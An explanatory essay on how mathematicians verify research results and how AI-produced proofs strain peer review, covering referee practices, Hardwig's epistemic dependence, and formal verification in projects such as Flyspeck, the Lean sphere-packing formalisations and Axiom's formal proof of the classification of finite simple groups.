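# Checking AI-produced research when few experts can follow every step

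## Why checking a research result depends on a few specialists

Checking a research result means finding out whether it is true before other people build on it. Researchers have mostly done this for one another. An author sends a paper to a journal, which asks a referee (an expert who judges the work before the editors accept it) for a report. After publication, other specialists find the remaining errors as they use the result. Both steps depend on people who know the specialty well enough to find a subtle error without being told where it is, and some areas of mathematics may have only five such people.

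By 2026 AI systems were producing proofs, calculations and scientific claims in specialized fields faster than the few experts in those fields could read them. We can ask whether such a result is correct, whether the checkers checked what the author claimed or something slightly different, and whether anyone understands it. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. Mathematics is a good place to start because it has the strictest standard of correctness and people have studied how mathematicians apply it.

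### What a proof is, and what its author leaves out

A mathematical proof is a series of statements that starts from axioms, which are assumptions mathematicians agree to accept, or from theorems already proved. Each later statement follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, we can write the numbers as 2m and 2n, where m and n are whole numbers. Their sum is 2m + 2n, which equals 2(m + n). Since m + n is a whole number, the sum is twice a whole number, which is what "even" means. A reader who can follow the algebra can check the whole proof without a laboratory or a data set.

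The proof above used the distributive law without naming it, and research proofs leave out much more. Greiffenhagen (2024), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, describes them as arguments that mathematicians address to other mathematicians, who would find the argument harder to follow if the author wrote out every step. So specialists write "it is easy to see that" and skip arguments their colleagues already know, even when those arguments would take an outsider weeks to work out.

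Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, borrow the philosopher Don Fallis's distinction between "enthymematic" and "untraversed" gaps. An author leaves an enthymematic gap by working through steps and then cutting them for brevity, and an untraversed gap by never trying to verify the missing steps directly. The two look alike in print, and only a reader who can supply the missing steps can tell whether they exist. This is why a patient outsider with a good grasp of logic still cannot check a research paper.

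Errors in mathematics can go unnoticed. In 1935 Maurice Lecat listed 500 published mistakes by 330 mathematicians. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that finding a mistake in an informal proof could take as much insight and luck as finding the proof.

### What referees do with a paper

A mathematics journal usually asks for only one referee's report, since a second referee would have to repeat the first one's work. Greiffenhagen interviewed 87 journal editors and 8 people who work for publishers, and collected 100 technical reports by referees. His interviewees said that refereeing a paper takes eight to ten hours on average. Some recalled spending 50 hours on a paper, and one did almost nothing else for six weeks. Finding a referee can also be hard. One interviewee estimated that, for some papers, perhaps five people in the world could read all the details.

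Few referees spend those hours checking proofs line by line. In March 2009, Geist and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 27 editors of mathematics journals and got 13 replies. Of the eleven editors who answered a question about how much a referee should check, six thought the referee should check every proof in detail, and five thought checking some of the proofs was enough. One of the six added that, realistically, an editor should be happy to find a referee who checks some of them. On average, the editors estimated that 52.3% of referees do a good job of checking correctness. The average was 61.3% among editors of top journals and 42.5% among editors of mid-level journals.

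Those percentages are guesses by about a dozen people who do not watch referees at work, but other studies point the same way. Andersen interviewed seven mathematicians and found, in Greiffenhagen's summary, that referees typically skip details and closely check only results that seem surprising or suspicious. Mejía-Ramos and Weber (2014) asked 54 mathematicians about refereeing and got widely varied answers, with some checking everything and others trusting certain authors. Their survey also found that mathematicians rely heavily on the authority of published sources, but Dreher and Heinze (2018) treat this finding with caution because more than half of the participants had never refereed a journal paper. None of these researchers planted errors in papers and counted how many the referees caught, so nobody knows what share of errors referees miss.

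Geist and colleagues also measured how often referees agree, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The one purely mathematical conference in their data scored 0.78, while two neuroscience journals and two information-science conferences averaged 0.13. These scores measure agreement on whether to accept a paper, which depends on taste as well as correctness, so they do not show that mathematicians can simply see whether a proof is right. Löwe, one of the three researchers, later argued that agreement between referees cannot show mathematics to be a special case.

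A good referee looks for the place where the proof could break. Greiffenhagen's interviewees described getting the outline first, then setting aside the steps they could do themselves with known techniques and concentrating on those they had no idea how to do. One explained that when a problem is famous, the experts have already tried it and know the bottleneck. Given a 70-page paper, this referee opens it at page 37, "because I know that this is where the action has to be". Warning signs include a theorem too strong for the methods behind it and a sudden drop in the level of detail.

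Referees rarely find plain mistakes. More often they cannot see how the author got from one line to the next, and write to ask. Two referees spent a summer checking Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem, exchanging daily emails with him. Wiles answered their questions easily until one of them, Nick Katz, asked about a step that turned out to contain a fundamental flaw. Katz had missed it when he sat through Wiles's lecture course on the proof. Wiles later found a way round it. Sometimes nobody can establish whether a result is correct. One editor could not persuade anyone to comment on a paper, and learned at a party that the specialists doubted the result but had not yet found the mistake.

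### How a theorem comes to be believed

The editors Greiffenhagen interviewed said that published errors come to light when someone tries to use the result, and that this person is very often the author. One interviewee had withdrawn a paper from *Inventiones Mathematicae*, a leading journal, after reading the printer's proofs and noticing a serious error that the referee had missed. If nobody uses a paper, its errors may never be found.

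The classic account of this process is *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), by the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis. They argued against the hope that programmers could prove software correct in the way that mathematicians prove theorems. They saw a proof as a message that colleagues read, discuss, rework and use, and they thought confidence in the theorem grows out of that activity. A formal verification could not earn confidence this way, they thought, because it was unreadable and nobody would ever discuss it. Their description of mathematicians fits well with what Greiffenhagen heard four decades later, but their case against formal proof looks weaker, because a computer can check a text that no person would want to read.

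A field can also accept a result before checking it thoroughly. Geist and colleagues recall that economists quickly accepted the theorem of Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu on equilibrium in a market economy. An associate editor at the journal *Econometrica* had picked the mathematician Cecil Phipps to check the mathematics thoroughly, and Phipps objected strongly to publication. The editors published the paper anyway. They had a favourable report of a few lines from another referee and a detailed comment from the associate editor, who had decided against a thorough check.

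Many mathematicians therefore want to hear from several experts before they use a theorem without reading its proof. *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020) offers a reason: experts with different backgrounds check proofs in different ways, so each additional expert who reports no errors makes a substantial error less likely. Additional experts who all check the same things add little assurance.

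William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, thought that counting theorems missed the purpose of proving them. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) quotes the central line of his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*: "What we are producing is human understanding." When people understand a proof, they can see which part of the argument the result depends on and where else they might use it. Their understanding also affects how much they trust the theorem. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) points out that one wrong sign can invalidate a long calculation, but readers who understand the strategy behind it have reason to expect that they can fix the error.

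### Hardwig's argument

The philosopher Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that it is rational to believe something based on evidence that one does not have and could not follow, and that science would be impossible otherwise.

1. Person A has evidence for a proposition p, having carried out the necessary inquiry. Person B has no such evidence, but has good reasons to believe that A carried out the inquiry and has good reasons for believing p.
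2. B's reasons are not themselves evidence for p. The case for p is no stronger after B hears about A than it was before. What B has is evidence that A knows the subject.
3. B may have no way of doing better. The inquiry may take years of training, B may lack the talent for it, and B may be unable to understand A's evidence even when A lays it out.
4. If B's belief were irrational all the same, then the more a society knew, the less rational its members would be, since nobody can hold more than a sliver of the evidence. Hardwig took this to be absurd.
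5. So B can rationally believe p on A's authority. B can ask a third expert about A, but that lengthens the chain of trust without removing it, and a sound chain has to end with someone who possesses the evidence.

One objection to step 2 is that a reliable expert's word counts as some evidence. Hardwig replied that if A has evidence for p and a rival expert has evidence against it, only A's evidence weighs against the rival's, and B's trust in A adds nothing to it. He also thought it mattered little whether B's reasons are called "evidence", because they depend on A's having evidence.

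Experts rely on one another for evidence they don't have themselves. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, on a family of short-lived "charmed" particles. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups then searched more than two million photographs and found 47 events that looked usable. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number was produced, and none had the skills to do the whole experiment. Hardwig saw two ways to describe such a case. Either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or it is the community that knows it, and its members may say "we know" but not "I know".

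This trust covers honesty as well as competence. An expert may be biased, lie, or refuse to admit a mistake, and Hardwig allowed that a layperson with grounds for suspicion may reasonably decline to defer. He thought these failings mattered less between peers, who can test the argument themselves and will expose them. He attributed scientists' horror at fraud to each of them seeing how much of their own work rests on results they could not verify. He returned to the subject in 1991 in *The Role of Trust in Knowledge*. Rolin's *Trust in Science* cites that paper for the premise that gathering and analysing the evidence often takes more time or money than any single scientist has.

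Even in mathematics, where a reader could in principle redo every argument, readers in practice don't have the time. The mathematician Thomas Hales, whom Geist and colleagues quote, wanted to cite a theorem of Frederick Almgren whose proof ran to 1,728 pages in preprint, and said he would feel very fortunate to get through it in a year. Anyone who cites such a theorem without reading its proof relies on the paper's referee and on the referees of the papers it cites. Hardwig is confident that peers will catch a bad argument, but they can do so only if such peers exist and have time to check it.

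### When the author is a machine

An AI system can produce a proof that no person has worked through. The chain of trust in Hardwig's step 5 then ends without reaching anyone who has the evidence, unless a competent checker works through the proof. Checking such a proof is harder than checking a colleague's.

The most obvious difficulty is volume. Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, imagines an AI system that writes 100 research papers a day, 99 of them correct, and concludes that he would not rely on it. At eight to ten hours a report, refereeing one day's output would take 800 to 1,000 hours, or a full working day for at least a hundred specialists. They would spend nearly all of that time confirming correct papers, and might still miss the flawed one. This example is hypothetical, but AI systems can already produce research at low cost. Collas reports that the solutions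 to ten long-open problems that OpenAI announced in August 2026 cost roughly $2,000 each, and notes that the company did not say how many attempts had failed.

Human authors also make errors, as Kontorovich grants, but readers have some idea of which human papers to worry about, based on what Klowden and Tao call the "smell" of an argument. A mathematician who handles the awkward special cases and knows where earlier attempts failed has usually got the proof right or nearly right, while a careless one tends to leave visible signs. Developers train language models to produce text that resembles correct proofs, so a machine's argument can look flawless whether or not it is correct. Fluent prose used to be weak evidence that the writer had taken care, but it isn't evidence of care when a machine produces it.

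Reputation is also less helpful for judging AI-produced research. Greiffenhagen found that referees go easier on an author with a sound record and look harder when that author strays into a new area. An author who publishes an error loses standing. An AI system could acquire a similar record through a measured error rate, but a single rate for everything it writes does not help a reader decide which paper to doubt. Small error rates also compound. If a paper relies on 50 earlier results, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.99 to the power 50, or about 60%.

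Checking a proof can also involve questioning its author. Katz found the flaw in Wiles's proof by sending Wiles questions until he got an answer that did not satisfy him. Collas complains that OpenAI's account of how it found its proofs names no co-author a puzzled reader could write to. A reader can question the model at any time instead, but a fluent answer is no more trustworthy than a well-written paper.

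Some mathematicians have concluded that machine-written proofs should meet a stricter standard. In *Discussion*, an online thread about AI-written proofs, Buzzard (2025) posted a slide from a talk by the mathematician Emily Riehl. She proposed that her colleagues not count machine-generated mathematical text as a proof until a computer has formally verified it. Riehl defended the double standard by arguing that readers can often supply an argument missing from a human proof, and that the theorem is often true even when a human's written proof contains a mistake. In both cases, the author knew more than they wrote down. Timothy Chow, another participant, replied that human and machine proofs cannot be cleanly separated, and that people will stop admitting to AI help if doing so means months of extra work. Chow is worried about enforcing the standard, but he does not rebut Riehl's reason for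 it.

### One bad step in ten thousand

Expertise helps a referee choose which steps of a proof to check. Suppose a proof has 10,000 steps and exactly one contains a fatal error. If a referee without that expertise picks 100 steps at random, the chance that the bad step is among them is 1%. For an even chance, the referee would have to read 5,000 steps.

Random checks work better for factory goods than for proofs. A random sample is enough to estimate roughly what share of goods are defective, but a single bad step breaks a proof. If 100 of a proof's 10,000 steps were bad, a random sample of 100 steps would include at least one of them about 64% of the time. If only one step were bad, the sample would include it 1% of the time. High accuracy at each step doesn't rule out such an error. A machine that gets each step right 99.999% of the time, with independent errors, would still make at least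 one error in about one in ten proofs of this length.

An expert does better by choosing which steps to check. If pᵢ is the probability that the flaw is at step i, a reader who would recognise the flaw on seeing it finds it with probability equal to the sum of pᵢ over the steps they read. For a reader who samples at random, every pᵢ is 1/10,000. Suppose an expert can name 200 delicate steps, and nine out of ten fatal errors by human authors fall among them. These numbers are invented, but the referee who opens the paper at page 37 is reasoning this way. Reading those 200 steps takes twice as much work as the random check, but it finds the flaw 90% of the time instead of 1%.

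The expert's advantage comes entirely from knowing where people go wrong. If a machine's errors are equally likely anywhere in the proof, an expert who reads the same 200 steps finds the flaw 2% of the time. If the machine is unusually reliable at the well-known bottleneck and errs in a routine lemma instead, the expert finds the flaw even less often. Adding another checker, human or AI, does not help if they read the same 200 steps.

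The worry has some basis. Klowden and Tao describe models that solved complex problems correctly, sometimes more accurately than human experts, but also made elementary errors such as asserting that all odd numbers are prime. Models have improved a great deal, and a serious proof from late 2026 is unlikely to contain an error that basic, but the example shows that a model can solve hard problems and still make elementary mistakes. Referees skip the easy parts of a proof because a human expert who can handle the hardest part can nearly always handle the rest. Human mistakes are sometimes in the skipped parts too, as Greiffenhagen's interviewees knew, because authors look least closely at what seems obvious to them. But there is less reason to assume that the easy parts are correct when a machine wrote the proof.

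### Checking every step by computer

Instead of choosing which steps to check, mathematicians can check them all with a proof assistant. The author, human or machine, writes every step of a proof in a formal language, and the software checks each one mechanically. Such systems have existed since the late 1960s. Most AI-written formal proofs in 2026 use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura first developed at Microsoft Research to certify that computer programs are free of bugs. Kontorovich, who sits on an advisory board for Lean, explains that the user enters a line, Lean accepts it or reports an error, and the screen shows "No goals" when nothing remains to prove. In Lean, the theorem about even numbers looks like this.

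```
theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := Even.add ha hb
```

The formal statement is everything before `:=`. It has two natural numbers, a and b (in Lean these are 0, 1, 2 and so on), the assumption that both are even, and the conclusion that their sum is even. The proof comes after `:=` and takes one step, because Mathlib already contains this fact under the name `Even.add`. Mathlib is a shared library of Lean definitions and theorems that hundreds of volunteers have written and reviewed, so its users don't have to derive everything from the axioms. It also includes "tactics", programs that fill in routine parts of a proof automatically.

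Tactics are complicated and may contain bugs, but nobody has to trust them, because the kernel, the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects each step, checks whatever they produce. A faulty tactic wastes the user's time, but Lean can accept a false statement only if the kernel is faulty or somebody has added an unjustified axiom. A proof that the kernel has accepted is a formal certificate. For the 10,000-step proof, this removes the sampling problem, since the kernel checks every step, including those that look easy. The obstacle has been the labour involved. Klowden and Tao estimate that turning an ordinary written proof into a formal one takes five to ten times as long as writing the original, which is why mathematicians want AI systems to do the translating, a task known as autoformalisation.

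A formal certificate guarantees only the formal statement. Suppose someone had typed `a < 0` where the example has `Even a`. No natural number is less than zero, so the statement would be true only because it applies to no numbers. Lean would accept a proof of it, but the theorem would have no bearing on sums of even numbers. Collas notes that no machine certifies that a statement means what its author intended. Kontorovich says he would happily build on ten formally verified papers a year, provided he had learned to read formal statements well enough to confirm that they mean what he wants.

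Almost anyone can check that a formal definition of even numbers matches what mathematicians mean by the term, but a research theorem may rest on a long chain of definitions that each need the same check. In September 2025, Kontorovich could not even state in Lean most of the theorems that interested him, because its library did not yet cover his part of number theory. Once the definitions exist, the people who can judge whether they are right are mostly the same few specialists who would have refereed the paper.

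## The Kepler conjecture: referees who could not finish, and a formal proof

In August 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture that combined a long written argument with extensive computer calculation. The referees worked on it for years but gave up before they could vouch for all of it. Hales then set out to check every step with a proof assistant, which took until 2014. By 2026 an AI system could finish formal proofs of two related theorems in about three weeks.

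### The conjecture and the 1998 proof

Johannes Kepler proposed in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which mathematicians call the face-centred cubic packing. Density is the share of a large container that the balls fill, in the limit as the container grows. For this packing it is π/√18, or about 74%.

Irregular arrangements make the conjecture hard to prove. Each ball sits in a region of space closer to its centre than to any other ball's centre. Hales (2024) explains in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that this region can be smaller than it is in the grocer's stacking, for instance when it is a regular dodecahedron. A packing can therefore be denser than the stacking in one spot, and a proof has to show that the packing always loses this gain elsewhere.

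Hales and Ferguson first reduced the problem to a finite one. They cut space into cells so that any counterexample would have to contain a bad cluster of one ball and its near neighbours. They drew each possible cluster as a graph, with a dot for each neighbouring ball and a line between two dots if their balls were close together. Any graph that came from a counterexample would have to meet a long list of conditions, and they called graphs that met them "tame". A computer search produced a list of more than 5,000 graphs that included all the tame ones.

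They then had to rule out every graph on the list. For each one, they wrote down the conditions that the distances and angles would have to satisfy, and showed that no numbers satisfy them all. These conditions are nonlinear and hard to solve, so they were loosened into linear conditions, which computers handle well using a method called linear programming. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) gives a small example. Suppose a cluster requires x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2. Replace x² with a new variable y, keeping only the fact that y ≥ 4. Then x + y must be at most 3, but it is also at least 2 + 4 = 6. The loosened conditions have no solution, so the original ones have none either. When the loosened conditions did have a solution, the program split the case into smaller ones and tried again.

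The proof also relies on about a thousand nonlinear inequalities, mostly in six variables or fewer, that must hold at every point of a box-shaped region. A computer cannot test infinitely many points, and it rounds its numbers. Hales and Ferguson therefore used interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges that are certain to contain the true value. Suppose we want to show that x − arctan(x) is positive for every x between 1 and 2. A crude interval calculation puts the value between −0.11 and 1.22, which doesn't rule out negative values. A better one, which uses the function's slope and curvature, puts it between 0.108 and 0.927, which proves that x − arctan(x) is positive throughout. If the range still includes zero, the program cuts the box into smaller boxes and repeats the calculation on each.

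### Twelve referees

The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned a panel of twelve referees to Hales's paper, while most mathematics papers get one. Hales recalls that the review went on for years, "until the referees became exhausted and quit". According to a book chapter on the National Academies website, Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal, wrote to him that the referees "have not been able to certify the correctness of the proof" and would not be able to in the future.

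According to the mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias, whom Hales and colleagues quote, the referees checked many specific assertions in detail and found each essentially correct. This gave them "a strong degree of conviction of the essential correctness of this proof approach". Pitt Chronicle's *Pitt Mathematician Honored for Solving 400-Year Mathematical Mystery* puts their certainty at 99%, but neither of Hales's accounts gives a percentage, and spot checks of this kind could not have produced one.

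The referees had reason to be strict. Most mathematicians already believed the conjecture, so they wanted a proof to remove the remaining doubt. Wu-Yi Hsiang, a professor at Berkeley, had claimed a proof around 1990, but Hales had published counterexamples to Hsiang's argument.

The *Annals* published an abridged version in 2005, and *Discrete and Computational Geometry* published the full proof in 2006, nearly eight years after submission. The referees had not completely certified it. The *Annals* editors also issued a policy on computer-assisted proofs. They wrote that the computer part "may not be checked line-by-line", but that the journal would examine the methods the authors had used to eliminate or minimise errors.

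### The four colour theorem and surveyability

Mathematicians had argued about computer proofs since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. They reduced the problem to more than a thousand configurations and used a computer to check them. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof, meaning that they could read it through and follow it, but nobody could survey this one. He argued that accepting it as a proof would change what the word means, because part of the evidence was a kind of experiment with a machine.

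One reply is that some human proofs, such as Almgren's 1,728 pages, are also too long for most readers to survey. Georges Gonthier's formal proof of the four colour theorem, completed in 2005 with the proof assistant Coq, is a better reply. It covers the computation as well as the written argument. Instead of surveying the configurations, a sceptic has to survey only the statement of the theorem and Coq's kernel, which is short enough for a person to read, and can repeat the check on a different machine. Tymoczko was right that some trust in hardware remains, but a tired human reader is more likely than a computer to slip on the thousandth case. His objection still holds if we want a proof to explain why the theorem is true, since a formal proof can be correct without explaining this to anyone.

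### How Flyspeck formalised the proof

Hales announced the Flyspeck project in January 2003. The name comes from the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler". He started it out of frustration, to "bypass the referees", though he also expected formal proof to become central to mathematics.

Much of the work was ordinary mathematics. The proof grew as Hales made it more precise. One draft reached nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal introduced a simpler way of cutting up space, and Hales rebuilt the proof around it. The new version had about 300 pages of text and three sets of computer calculations. The text served as a blueprint, a detailed plan that divides a proof into small lemmas so that different people can formalise them separately, as teams in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi did.

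They formalised the written argument in a proof assistant called HOL Light. In ordinary notation, the formal statement is as follows.

> For every packing V of balls of radius 1, there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, a ball of radius r contains at most πr³/√18 + cr² of the centres.

Dividing by r³ turns the number of balls into a density, and the extra term becomes c/r, which shrinks to zero as the container grows. The team counted balls to keep volume out of the statement, so a reader checking that it is Kepler's conjecture has fewer definitions to verify.

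The team then dealt with the three computer calculations.

1. **The list of graphs.** Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow used a second proof assistant, Isabelle. They rewrote the original Java search program as a function in Isabelle's logic and proved that the search cannot miss a tame graph. Then they ran it and confirmed that every graph it produced was on the list. After Hales revised the proof, the list had 18,762 graphs, and the search went through about two billion graphs to confirm it.
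2. **The linear programs.** There were 43,078 of these. An ordinary program, which nobody had to trust, looked for a way to add up the inequalities that gives a contradiction, and HOL Light only did the adding. In the example above, x + y ≤ 3, −x ≤ −2 and −y ≤ −4 add up to 0 ≤ −3. If the outside program made a mistake, the sum would give no contradiction and HOL Light would prove nothing. Checking all the sums took about 15 hours.
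3. **The nonlinear inequalities.** Alexey Solovyev wrote a procedure that performs each arithmetic operation as a logical deduction, which is far slower than a processor's built-in arithmetic. The team cut the inequalities into more than 23,000 pieces and checked them in parallel during July and August 2014, using about 5,000 processor-hours. A second run at Radboud University gave identical results.

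The project finished in August 2014 and came to about half a million lines of code. Hales estimated that it had taken 20 work-years.

### What Flyspeck found, and what it left to trust

The Flyspeck team corrected hundreds of small errors. The most significant was in the "main estimate", the most technically challenging part of the original text. Hales and five co-authors corrected it in *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009). The version published in 2006 contained this error, so twelve referees had missed a mistake where experts tend to look hardest. They were right about the overall approach, since Hales and his co-authors could repair the argument and the theorem is true. The Flyspeck team also found a bug in the Java program that listed the graphs. The original calculation never triggered it, but it caused an early draft of the new proof to miss two graphs, each a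 possible counterexample that nobody had ruled out.

Hales and colleagues formalised a different proof from the 1998 one, so they do not claim to have verified the original. Their formal proof establishes the theorem, but the original text and code may still contain other errors.

HOL Light's kernel is only a few hundred lines long, and specialists have examined it closely. Mark Adams also exported the main part of the proof and checked it again in a separate system, HOL Zero. The team worried more about the link between the two proof assistants. HOL Light takes the graph result from Isabelle as an assumption, which the team translated by hand. If the two systems defined "tame" differently, each kernel could accept its half of the proof even though the Isabelle result did not establish what HOL Light assumed. Hales calls this translation "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project".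 The inequalities required less trust. The team proved them in separate sessions and combined them in a modified version of HOL Light, which accepts a theorem from another session only if a digital fingerprint of the theorem and all its definitions matches.

To help readers confirm that the definitions have their usual meanings, the team proved a list of familiar facts about them. One gives a bound on the difference between their π/4 and the sum of any number of terms of 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − …. Hales and colleagues say that only a small part of an audit needs specialised mathematical expertise, and that a trained user of the two proof assistants can do the rest. The *Annals* had needed twelve experts who could follow the whole argument, and they could not finish checking it.

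### From 20 work-years to three weeks

In 2016 Maryna Viazovska solved the sphere packing problem in dimension 8, where a sphere is the set of points at a fixed distance from a centre. Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies had shown that any function meeting certain conditions gives an upper bound on the density of a packing. Viazovska found a function that gives a bound equal to the density of a known arrangement, the E₈ packing, so no packing can be denser. That density is π⁴/384, or about 25%. She and four colleagues soon solved dimension 24 in a similar way.

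Sidharth Hariharan and Viazovska began formalising the dimension 8 proof in Lean in March 2024. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, report that the project had a blueprint and about 20,000 lines of code when Gauss, an AI system built by the company Math, Inc., took over the remaining work. Gauss finished the proof in five days. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) reports that Gauss then formalised the dimension 24 proof in two weeks, starting from the published paper and building on the dimension 8 result.

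| | Kepler conjecture | Dimension 8 | Dimension 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof assistants | HOL Light and Isabelle | Lean | Lean |
| Time | 2003 to 2014, about 20 work-years | Nearly two years led by people, then 5 days by Gauss | 2 weeks by Gauss |
| Length of code | About 500,000 lines | About 60,000 lines after cleaning up | About 120,000 to 130,000 lines |
| What people contributed | The blueprint and the formal proof | The blueprint, the main definitions and, with some AI help, the first 20,000 lines | The original paper and the earlier work on dimension 8 |

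Sources give different lengths for the dimension 24 proof. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. told Scientific American that it was around 120,000 lines, which fits the company's figure of roughly 200,000 for both dimensions. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* gives more than 200,000 for dimension 24 alone, but that is probably the total for both.

AI accounts for only part of the difference between Flyspeck and the later projects. Viazovska's proof does not require ruling out thousands of graphs, and Mathlib already contained many of the definitions it needed. An AI formalisation of the Kepler conjecture itself would be a fairer test, but Lean's *Kepler conjecture (optimal sphere packing in ℝ³)* still listed that as unsolved in June 2026. The best available comparison comes from the dimension 8 project. Math, Inc. reports that the human team had expected to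 need six more months, so Gauss was about 36 times faster than that estimate on the same blueprint. The company's announcement does not give the computing cost.

Gauss also produced code that people found hard to use. Hariharan and colleagues describe some proofs that run to hundreds of lines and separate proofs of facts as trivial as 4 = 2 + 2. They found that generating the proof was easier than cutting it from 80,000 lines to 60,000, and in April 2026 they were still working out how closely it follows the argument they had planned. They can still confirm what Gauss proved by relying on definitions that people wrote before it took over. The statement of the main theorem is one line of Lean, which equates the greatest possible packing density in dimension 8 with the density of the E₈ packing.

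Nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem. Avigad's *Mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026) explains that the team wanted to understand the proof better and to build a library that others could use. Avigad adds that the team had welcomed help from AI companies but had not expected one to finish the project for a splashy result. The mathematician Matt Ballard called this a "drive-by proving". Hariharan told Scientific American that part of the work was meant to be the basis of an undergraduate thesis. Poiroux said that Math, Inc. had not fully considered the consequences. The company has since been working with the team to make the code usable.

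Formal proofs have kept growing in size. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of copies of its model Claude formalised the theorem in 11 days, a job people had expected to take years. The result has 13 million lines of Lean, about 26 times as many lines as Flyspeck.

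## Finite simple groups, Voevodsky's error and the abc conjecture: relying on trusted colleagues

The referees of the Kepler proof said openly that they had not finished checking it. More often, mathematicians accept a theorem because a few specialists vouch for it, and outsiders cannot tell how much those specialists have read. Group theorists announced the classification of finite simple groups while part of the proof was missing, though the theorem turned out to be true. Vladimir Voevodsky's readers trusted him and missed a mistake in a key lemma. Specialists still disagreed about the claimed proof of the abc conjecture 14 years after it appeared.

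### The longest proof in mathematics

A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Doing two of these rotations in a row gives the same result as one of the 24, and each rotation has an inverse that undoes it. Finite groups break down into simple groups, which do not break down further, much as whole numbers break down into primes.

The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of these building blocks. It contains the cyclic groups of prime order, such as the five rotations of a regular pentagon, and the alternating groups, which consist of the rearrangements of five or more objects that an even number of swaps can produce. It also contains 16 infinite families called groups of Lie type, which are built from finite number systems, and 26 "sporadic" groups that belong to no family. The largest of these, the Monster,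 has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

The hardest part was proving that nothing is missing. Ronald Solomon, one of the group theorists involved, told the magazine Plus that no chemist would be embarrassed if someone discovered a new element. A new finite simple group would embarrass many mathematicians, because they claim to have proved there are no more.

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In an early landmark from 1963, Walter Feit and John Thompson took 255 pages to prove that every non-cyclic finite simple group has an even number of elements. Such a group must contain an involution, a transformation that undoes itself when repeated. Much of the later work identified groups by studying which of their elements commute with an involution.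 In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein set out a 16-step plan for completing the classification, and in 1983 he announced that it was complete.

### The missing case

Gorenstein was wrong about the quasithin groups, which are roughly those that resemble small matrix groups over number systems where 1 + 1 = 0. He believed that Geoffrey Mason had settled the case in a manuscript of about 800 pages, but the manuscript was incomplete and Mason never published it. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith settled the case in 2004, in two volumes totalling 1,221 pages. Another, smaller repair to the classification appeared in 2008.

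For about 20 years, people cited the classification of finite simple groups although nobody had fully proved it. They used the list constantly and never met a group that was missing from it, but this was weak evidence that the theorem was true. They mostly worked with groups they already knew, and could easily have missed one as large as the Monster. A few specialists found the gap in the proof when they went back to the manuscript.

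Hardwig's chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence, and for the classification those people were getting old. Thomas Hales wrote in *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) that the project "consumed an entire generation of group theorists". In the 1980s Gorenstein and Richard Lyons, soon joined by Solomon, began a second-generation proof, which collects the argument in one series of books that a newcomer could study. Gorenstein died in 1992, two years before the first volume appeared. Aschbacher and Smith wrote their quasithin volumes so that the new proof could use them too. The tenth volume of the series came out in 2023. In late 2024 a participant in the Lean community's online chat said that the final volumes were near completion and that the whole series would be around 5,000 pages, a third of the original length.

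### What Axiom's formal proof found

On 26 October 2026 Axiom, a company that builds AI systems for mathematics, released the first complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, written in Lean. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce the proof, which has 43.1 million lines. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that it follows the first-generation proof.

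Most of the errors Axiom found in the published papers were minor, such as misprints and missing assumptions, but the company called 34 of them noteworthy. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), describes one in Aschbacher and Smith's repair of the quasithin case. They state in a lemma that two quantities are always equal, but for a group called SL₂(5) one is 1 and the other is 2. Replacing the equation with an inequality makes the lemma true. But a later argument relied on the equation, so the team also had to extend an earlier part of the proof.

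The most serious error was in John Walter's 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which helps to show that the list is complete. Walter assumed that a certain operation, applied to any group in a particular family of simple groups, would always lead to other groups in that family. The agents found a counterexample in PSL₂(49), a group built from 2 × 2 matrices over a number system with 49 elements. PSL₂(49) belongs to the family, but the operation leads from it to PSL₂(7), which is not in the family. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its proof was flawed.

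Axiom consulted Lyons and Solomon about the problem. A theory Solomon published in 1976 suggested another route, and the agents used it to prove a new result that filled the gap. After the formal proof was finished, Axiom's mathematicians found a shorter route through the older literature that did not need the new result.

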